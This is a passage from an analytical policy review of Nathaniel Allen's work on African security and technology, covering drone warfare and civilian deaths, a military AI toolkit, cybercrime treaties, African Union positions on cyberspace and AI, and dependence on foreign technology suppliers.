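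But the two positions are not fully consistent. Allen and Okpali had described the widespread adoption of autonomous weapons as part of a steady evolution, while in 2025 Allen announced "a new age of autonomous warfare". Events had given him reason to expect faster change. In 2022, armed groups' use of drone swarms was still speculative. From September 2024, the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary side in Sudan's civil war, launched swarms at the city of El Fasher. In February 2025, jihadists in Burkina Faso reportedly dropped bombs made from plastic bottles on army positions during an attack on Djibo.

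Other analysts are closer to Allen's 2022 position. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* concludes that drones "have not dramatically shifted the balance for African militaries". allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* acknowledges that both sides in Sudan gained ground with drones, but argues that drones rarely deliver victory. Allen would agree with much of this. He claims that drones caused decisive territorial shifts in Libya, Ethiopia and Sudan, but gaining territory does not necessarily end a war, and Libya is still divided. The word "revolution" fits how armies and rebels now fight in Africa, but not the results.

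### Civilian deaths

Civilian deaths from drones in Africa have risen sharply. The charity Drone Wars UK counted about 943 civilians killed there by drones in the three years to November 2024, according to allAfrica's *West Africa*. AllMind's *Drone Strikes Kill Nearly 900 Sudan Civilians This Year, UN Says* reported in May that the UN had counted at least 880 in Sudan alone in the first months of 2026. The two counts may use different methods, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The UN calls armed drones the leading cause of civilian deaths in Sudan's war.

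Larger figures often include more than civilians killed by drones. The ADF article put civilian deaths at 1,418 in 2023, up from 149 in 2020, but both figures include deaths from strikes by ordinary aircraft. The conflict monitor ACLED counted at least 2,670 people killed by drones in Sudan's war in 2025, including fighters and civilians, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Drone deaths rose by 600 percent that year and drone attacks by 81 percent, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people as the year before.

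Some of these deaths are mistakes by armies that say they want to avoid them. ADF's *Analysts weigh risks of artificial intelligence for military purposes* (2025) reports that the consultancy Beacon documented 18 mistaken drone strikes by the Nigerian military, which killed more than 400 civilians over six or seven years. Beacon's director, Kabir Adamu, told an Africa Center webinar that the military had created several units to check compliance with international law. Because these units belong to the military, they do not provide the outside oversight that Allen wants for surveillance.

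### The 2026 toolkit

The toolkit that Allen's group produced for armies is a collective work of the Africa Center, so its positions are not simply his. After a webinar series on AI strategy, the Center brought 15 people it describes as "African warfighters and experts" from 13 countries to Washington in April 2025. ADF reports that their discussions form the framework of the 76-page document. A strategy that met Allen's 2022 standard would also need to involve companies and civil society.

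Its five parts cover why armies might adopt AI, where they can apply it, how to manage it, how to adapt it to African conditions, and how to write a strategy. It also has more than 20 case studies and tools for managing risk. In the 2022 essay, Allen and Okpali called AI's impact on organised violence limited, but the Africa Center now calls AI an "increasingly embedded tactical reality" and expects it to underpin the future of warfare.

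The section on management covers the life cycle of an AI system. An army first defines the objective, then develops the software and algorithm, deploys the system, maintains it, and retires it when it no longer meets the objective. Because the army has to state what a system is for before paying for it, an auditor can check whether the system serves that purpose.

Morocco uses AI for preventive maintenance on its drones, which doesn't put anyone's rights at stake. The system is meant to predict which part will fail, so engineers can test it by comparing the number of breakdowns before and after it is introduced. If breakdowns do not decrease, the air force should stop using it.

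Zambia uses AI to look for signs of human trafficking in data from ports of entry, tollbooths and other sources. The purpose is good, but the same records show where everyone else has been, including opposition politicians. Under the test that ADF describes, the army or police would have no reason to retire such a system if it met its objective every year, even if it were unlawful. The test should also include legality and harm to people who are not suspects. Allen's rule about due process would add both criteria if governments applied it to the toolkit's systems.

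Mauritania's national AI strategy is one of the few that pay specific attention to defence. This makes the country a natural model for the toolkit's last part, though a strategy is evidence only of planning.

The toolkit is guidance that no army has to follow. ADF mentions resources on the ethical use of AI, and the Africa Center mentions the risk tools, but neither describes a minimum standard for human control or outside oversight. Governments still have to decide whether a person must approve each strike, who reviews the legality of a new weapon, and whether a parliament or court can inspect a system and shut it down. Allen's earlier writing about surveillance was firmest on these decisions.

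### Adoption before oversight

The argument for helping armies anyway is that they and their enemies are already buying the technology. Since 2023, ACLED has recorded at least 69 drone strikes by insurgents in Mali and Burkina Faso. Allen told ADF that it would not be very hard to fit a commercial drone with a camera that lets it pick out a target and steer towards it without a human, and that he would not rule out armed groups doing so. Officers who have read about the risks should also buy more carefully than those who have heard only sales pitches.

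The Institute for Security Studies' *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?* reports supporters' claims that AI would make strikes more precise, and that machines might reduce looting and sexual violence because they feel no stress or hatred. It also warns that the technology will eventually fall into the wrong hands. The claim about looting is the stronger one because drones cannot loot, but Allen says ground troops still have to hold the territory, and those troops can loot. Greater precision also doesn't protect people when an army has the wrong target or intends to hit civilians.

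Oyewole, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa*, recommends weighing the benefits of these weapons against their risks. He expects fewer military casualties and lower operating costs, but also sees risks to human rights, democracy, sovereignty and regional stability. This approach is sensible, but the army gets most of the benefits while civilians bear many of the risks, so if the army decides alone, it will probably buy too many of these weapons.

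AI also makes it harder to assign responsibility for a bad strike, because it spreads the decision across politicians, commanders, operators and suppliers, who can each blame the others. According to the International Bar Association article, this is no defence under the case law of the International Criminal Court if the accused knew that the system might lead to crimes. A written risk assessment, which the toolkit encourages, could help to prove such knowledge. Because that could also deter generals from writing one, the law should make the assessment compulsory.

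The concern about oversight is a reason for armies to adopt some kinds of AI later than others, but not to reject all of it. They can use AI for maintenance and logistics now, because mistakes there are mostly expensive but reversible. Systems that track people or select targets should wait until someone outside the armed forces can inspect them. Waiting would slow armies somewhat against insurgents who face no such rules. It need not delay jammers, radar and other defences against drones, which Allen says armies need most urgently.

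The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposes that weapons buyers write conditions into their contracts, which they could do without waiting for better courts. A supplier would have to declare a weapon's autonomous functions and targeting limits, give access to test evidence and report incidents. The buyer would verify these claims at delivery and after every software update, and could suspend or end the contract if they proved false. One small army has little power to demand this from a Turkish or Chinese manufacturer, and a government that dislikes scrutiny could leave the clauses out. The Future Society therefore wants African states to agree on common terms through the African Union and regional blocs, which would also let them share the cost of testing.

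## The African Union, regional bodies and foreign partners

Few African states can bargain with a large foreign manufacturer or trace a cyberattack through several countries on their own. Allen therefore wants them to share some of this work through the 55-member African Union (AU) and regional blocs. He also recommends what they should buy from abroad and what foreign partners should fund.

### The Malabo Convention

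In 2022 Allen and colleagues advised governments to adopt treaties that let them share evidence and extradite suspects. They suggested two, without preferring either. One was the Malabo Convention, and the other was the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which countries outside Europe can join. Police need such cooperation when, for example, a thief in one country robs a bank in another through servers in a third, because they must get evidence from foreign companies quickly and in a form that a court will accept.

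Mauritania became the fifteenth country to ratify the Malabo Convention in May 2023, and the convention entered into force the following month, nine years after AU leaders adopted it. The 15 did not include Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco or Ethiopia, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force*. São Tomé and Príncipe became the sixteenth to ratify in February 2024. South Africa and Nigeria had signed but not yet ratified, according to a country list from the African Union (2024).

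The Malabo Convention still had 16 ratifications in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention*, a campaign page, gives 20 for 2026 but does not name the countries, so the figure is hard to check. Kenya could be the next to ratify. Its cabinet approved the treaty in 2025, but the National Assembly had not by September 2026, according to Naliaka's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (2026).

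Chatham House blames the treaty's structure for its slow progress. The treaty combines electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity, which African countries usually cover in separate laws with differing definitions. A government that dislikes one part has to reject all three. Many in Kenya also believe the country's own laws are already better than the treaty.

The newer United Nations cybercrime convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Within a week, 21 African countries had signed it, as many as had signed the Malabo Convention in ten years. The UN treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and ratifying is harder than signing. But it may prove more useful for Allen's purpose because it is open to countries outside Africa, where many of the victims, servers and technology companies are.

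Allen and colleagues were too generous in describing the Malabo Convention as a way to fight cybercrime while respecting human rights. According to the Youth Democracy Cohort, its wording leaves room for repression and no mechanism monitors whether governments comply. Rwanda ratified it in 2019 despite reportedly using Pegasus spyware. allAfrica's *Gambia* reports that Janet Sallah-Njie, vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, still wants governments to ratify the convention as a legal basis for curbing unchecked surveillance. It could serve that purpose only where a court is willing to enforce it against the security services.

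Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues in *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (allAfrica, 2026) that African states have enough legal texts and too little practice in working together. His main evidence is Operation Serengeti 2.0, in which Interpol coordinated police from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom between June and August 2025. They made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million.

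However, arrests are a poor measure of how much crime remains. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in Interpol's 2026 assessment, although better reporting could explain part of the rise. Chatham House puts Africa's annual losses at more than $4 billion. These estimates are too far apart to show whether joint operations are reducing crime. But the operations do produce evidence and recover money now, while a treaty helps only once there are investigators who can use it.

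### Common positions

A common African position is a stance that AU members agree on and use in international negotiations. In 2021 Allen and van der Waag-Cowling, writing for Brookings, recommended adopting such positions where African interests already coincide, for example on preventing civilian casualties from military cyber operations and deterring attacks on critical infrastructure. They considered data sovereignty and the accountability of social media companies too contentious for a common position. On those issues, they wanted Africa's leading countries and experts to take a larger part in international talks.

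The AU has since done something close to what they asked. In January 2024 its Peace and Security Council, the body responsible for responding to conflicts, unanimously adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* describes its eleven sections, including those on sovereignty and due diligence (a state's duty to stop others from using its territory to cause harm abroad). Digital Watch's *African Union submits position on international law to OEWG* reported that the AU then submitted the position to the UN working group on cybersecurity.

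This gives African diplomats an agreed text to negotiate from, which small delegations need most. It does not set up the monitoring and exchange of warnings that Allen and van der Waag-Cowling also had in mind. Agreement within Africa also does not guarantee results elsewhere. The Institute for Security Studies calls the 2005 Ezulwini Consensus, on reforming the UN Security Council, the most prominent example of Africa's collective diplomacy, but two decades later Africa still has no permanent seat on the council.

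A common position on AI is taking longer. The African Union Peace and Security Council called for one in March 2025, and in April 2026 it was still asking the AU Commission, the organisation's executive, to speed up the work. The Council's *Communiqué* (2026) went further on data sovereignty than Allen and van der Waag-Cowling had thought practical. It supports data localisation (storing data in the country it comes from), technology transfer and the disclosure of source code. But the Council decided this alone, and the AU's full membership may be harder to persuade.

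### Response teams and AU departments

Allen and colleagues thought that AfricaCERT, an association of African incident response teams, could lead the creation of regional and continental teams if it had more money and expertise. These teams would pass on warnings about foreign threats, help several countries recover from the same attack, and support new national teams. Allen and van der Waag-Cowling had earlier suggested that AfricaCERT could become the platform for an African counterpart to the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

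There has been less progress on incident response than on common positions. ECOWAS, the West African bloc, has a programme to train auditors in SIM3, a method for judging how well a response team is organised. This is useful because a bank or government will hesitate to send details of its weaknesses to a team it knows nothing about. But the programme still falls far short of a regional team that can help during an attack.

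Skweyiya-Gushu proposes a regular continental exercise modelled on NATO's Locked Shields, in which about 4,000 people from 41 countries defended simulated systems in 2026. African police, response teams, regulators, banks and telecom companies would practise responding to an imaginary attack on a target such as a regional electricity network or a mobile-money service. AfricaCERT could help to run this exercise long before it could staff a round-the-clock continental centre. The exercise would reveal ordinary problems that tend to be left out of strategies, such as an out-of-date telephone number or a ministry that needs three signatures before it can share a file.

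Allen and colleagues also proposed in their 2022 report that the AU's security and political departments manage, or at least take an active part in, programmes on emerging technology. Otherwise, network experts and conflict experts would work separately.

In June 2024 the Council ordered much the same thing for AI. According to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it told the department for political affairs, peace and security to work with the department for infrastructure and energy to set up an expert advisory group and propose options for governing AI, including its military use. The group formed in March 2025 and met in Nairobi that December to discuss its plans. There is no sign that Allen's advice prompted this. The AU's arrangement is also narrower, since the 2022 report covered organised crime and extremist groups as well as new technology for peace operations.

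Two departments have worked together, but Dersso and Habu (2026) warn in *From Optimism to AI Realism* that the many AI initiatives in different parts of the AU could still produce conflicting policies. They want a single framework based on existing African law, including the Malabo Convention.

### Military AI

The AU adopted its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2024. Critics complain that it leaves out military use. The Council's summary supports them, since it lists the strategy's aims as development, capabilities, lower risks, investment and cooperation. A finance or health ministry can work with these aims, but an army can't use them to decide whether a drone may choose its own target.

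The Council has tried to address the omission separately. Its April 2026 communiqué calls for rules in line with international humanitarian law and "meaningful human control". The phrase is popular partly because governments can interpret it differently. One government may require a person to approve every strike, while another may require only that an officer can switch the system off. Dersso and Habu want the Council to examine autonomous weapons, AI-driven drones and the use of algorithms to select targets more closely. This seems more urgent than some of the communiqué's other subjects, such as an African AI fund, given how many civilians drones are already killing in Sudan.

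The next chance to agree on something more precise will be in Nairobi, where Kenya will host the fourth summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain on 14 and 15 April 2027. These summits bring together governments, armed forces, companies and researchers. *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, from Kenya's Ministry of Defence, gives the dates and describes a preparatory event that Kenya held at the UN with South Korea and the Netherlands.

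Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the summit would concentrate on "practical implementation" through training, stronger institutions and international cooperation (Capital FM Kenya, *Kenya to Host 2027 Global Summit on Military AI*, 2026). That emphasis resembles that of the Africa Center's toolkit for armies. It could also help governments avoid their main disagreement, over how much human oversight to require. If the AU finishes its common position on AI before April, African delegations could press for a definite standard.

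### The headquarters breach

The breach of the AU's Chinese-built headquarters in Addis Ababa helps explain Allen's advice on foreign suppliers. From 2012, the AU's systems sent large amounts of data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. The AU's network engineers discovered the transfers, and the organisation replaced servers and other hardware. The affair became public in 2018, and Chinese officials denied spying. Japanese security researchers later alerted the AU to a second breach.

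Allen and van der Waag-Cowling agree with most analysts that the case shows Africa's weakness, but they also see evidence of local skill, because African engineers found the first breach and took steps to stop it. They add that relying on more than one partner makes spying harder.

The engineers mattered because someone had to notice heavy network traffic at an hour when the offices were empty. A buyer that leaves all its maintenance to the supplier may never look. But data had already been leaving for years, and the AU needed outside help to find the second breach. The case is a good argument for paying local staff to monitor networks.

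The AU case is a weaker argument for supplier diversification, because the Japanese researchers helped by giving a warning, and the AU did not need to buy Japanese equipment to receive it. Buying from several suppliers mainly protects availability, one of the three properties that attackers target. If one company withdraws its service or one cable breaks, others can carry the traffic. Diversification does less for confidentiality, because every supplier may be able to spy on the part it built. A ministry with routers from one country and cameras from another could be spied on by two foreign companies.

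### Who supplies what

In 2021 Allen and van der Waag-Cowling wrote that the Chinese company Huawei had made 70 percent of Africa's 4G base stations, the equipment that connects phones to a mobile network. A foreign power could in theory shut such equipment down or hide weaknesses in it. The two argued for buying from several suppliers, partly because a government with alternatives can bargain. Ethiopia, for example, had built most of its telecom network with Chinese firms but then awarded a major licence to an American-backed group led by Kenya's Safaricom.

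Allen returned to the subject in *Demystifying External Actor Influence in Africa's Technology Sector*, a November 2024 article for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies. He divided the sector into five layers and looked at who supplies each one.

| Layer | Main suppliers in Allen's 2024 account |
|---|---|
| Applications | Chinese developers made 36 of the 100 most used apps, American 23, European 11 and African 7 |
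| Operating systems | American companies have more than 90 percent of the market |
| Consumer products | Chinese companies sell about 36 percent of mobile devices, and South Korea's Samsung 31 percent |
| Infrastructure | Chinese companies reportedly built up to three-quarters of mobile networks; undersea cables are more competitive |
| Service providers | South Africa's MTN leads with 23 percent of subscribers |

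Allen concludes that no single foreign power controls African technology, and that African governments, companies and consumers have more influence than outsiders usually assume. African governments together spend more on digital infrastructure than foreign states do, and private investment is four times government investment. Kenya's government owns 35 percent of the telecoms company Safaricom. The Chinese company Transsion succeeded by designing phones for African buyers, with room for several SIM cards, keyboards in local languages and cameras that recognise dark-skinned faces in low contrast.

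His evidence supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Choice in one layer does not make up for dependence in another. A country with many phone brands still depends on one company if that company built its only network. Allen's count of leading suppliers also overstates how diverse African technology is, because its nine American entries belong to four companies. Google accounts for five of them: Chrome, YouTube, Calendar, Android and the Equiano cable.

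Allen and La Lime offered a theory of African influence in an academic article the same year. They argued that because digital technology is cheap, spreads quickly and has limited use for coercion, African elites can use it to acquire capabilities and play foreign partners off against each other, as they have long done in other fields.

One of their cases is Ethiopia's purchase of digital infrastructure and surveillance technology. Besides Chinese networks, Ethiopia bought European and Israeli spyware, which researchers found on the devices of journalists and dissidents. Ethiopia exercised its own agency and diversified its suppliers, but the spyware made those people less safe. Allen's advice to buy from several countries therefore needs to be combined with his rules on surveillance and the export limits he asks of foreign governments.

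*Why US Tech Giants Need Africa*, a 2023 Project Syndicate article by Allen and the Kenyan researcher Nanjira Sambuli, discusses the challenges that American platforms must address to expand in Africa. If these companies need African customers, dependence is mutual, and African governments have some power to set conditions. Nigeria or a regional bloc has more of this power than a country of two million people, which is another reason for governments to negotiate together.

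### Sovereignty and competition

The AU Council wants Africa to control its AI technology "in the entire AI ecosystem". Allen takes a more modest position, arguing that every country depends on others for some technology because a few specialised producers make the chips and leading AI models. He says African states should reduce the risks of dependence through competition and security rules.

Current figures support Allen's view. Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of its data centre capacity, iAfrica reports, and its five largest markets together have less capacity than France had in 2024. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, launched an AI data centre in South Africa, but with the American chipmaker NVIDIA.

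The Council's specific demands also have drawbacks. Data localisation makes a citizen's records harder for foreign courts to obtain, but easier for the citizen's own security services. Source code lets a buyer look for backdoors, but only if the buyer has specialists who can read it and check that the installed software matches. The source code of an AI system would reveal less, because much of the system's behaviour comes from training rather than from the code.

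Competition alone would still leave African countries choosing between foreign products indefinitely. Public procurement rules, local skills and African-language data would gradually reduce that dependence, and are compatible with both positions.

South Africa has refused to choose between American and Chinese AI, in line with Allen and van der Waag-Cowling's advice to diversify. They had already credited the country with considerable diversity in products and partners. Diversifying works best for a country with a mature technology industry, which can make different systems work together and find staff to secure them. A smaller state may be better protected by one well-maintained system than by three that nobody fully understands.

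Diversification also requires other sellers. *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* (Akwagyiram, 2026) reports that a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, backed by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, will not go ahead. Chinese activity in African technology grew by $9.9 billion in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to The Cairo Review's *The Digital Silk Road and Africa's Connectivity Future*. A government that loses an American project may find that its only serious remaining offer is Chinese.

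AI companies are also making their own arrangements with governments. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that Kenya signed a declaration with the American company in September 2026 on cooperation in responsible AI, research and applications, days after Anthropic had named the country in a report on misuse of its systems. Kenya can gain useful information about threats this way, but would be wise to keep the same access open to Anthropic's competitors.

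### American advice and American interests

The United States has a stake in these choices. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a programme to export complete American AI packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Tucker, Matchett and colleagues (2026) wrote *Developing an Africa-focused tech agenda for the United States to outcompete China* for American strategists. An American package would give a country with Chinese networks a second supplier, but it would also deepen the country's dependence on American technology if its computers and phones already run on American software. Allen's principle requires checking each layer of technology, whereas a policy of outcompeting China favours the American product in every layer.

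Advice to rely less on Huawei suits Allen's employer, the US Defense Department, but depending on one supplier is dangerous regardless of who warns against it. The AU's engineers discovered the danger to their own organization without American prompting.

The effect of his position is easier to see in his choice of examples. The 2024 article opens with Chinese spying on the AU and on Kenyan ministries. Neither the article nor the 2022 report's chapter on espionage includes an American case, although Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures described how US intelligence collected data through American internet companies. The article raises the security of operating systems when discussing the growth of Huawei's HarmonyOS, but not when discussing the American companies' 90 percent share.

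On the other hand, Allen publishes that share. He also advises officials who fear espionage to consider Signal instead of Meta's WhatsApp, because Signal collects less user data and does not share it with advertisers or governments. Both apps are American, so he is judging them by how they work.

Allen and colleagues want foreign donors to offer Africans cheap or free training, which is work the Africa Center itself does. But they also want donors to send money through African-led bodies, including AfricaCERT and the AU's group of cybersecurity experts, which would give American institutions less control over it. Chatham House likewise warns that foreign powers could end up setting the terms if African states leave others to implement treaties.

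African officials can correct for Allen's selection of cases by asking every supplier the same questions, whether it is Huawei or Microsoft. They should ask who can access the data, which government can compel the company to hand it over, and whether local engineers may inspect the equipment.
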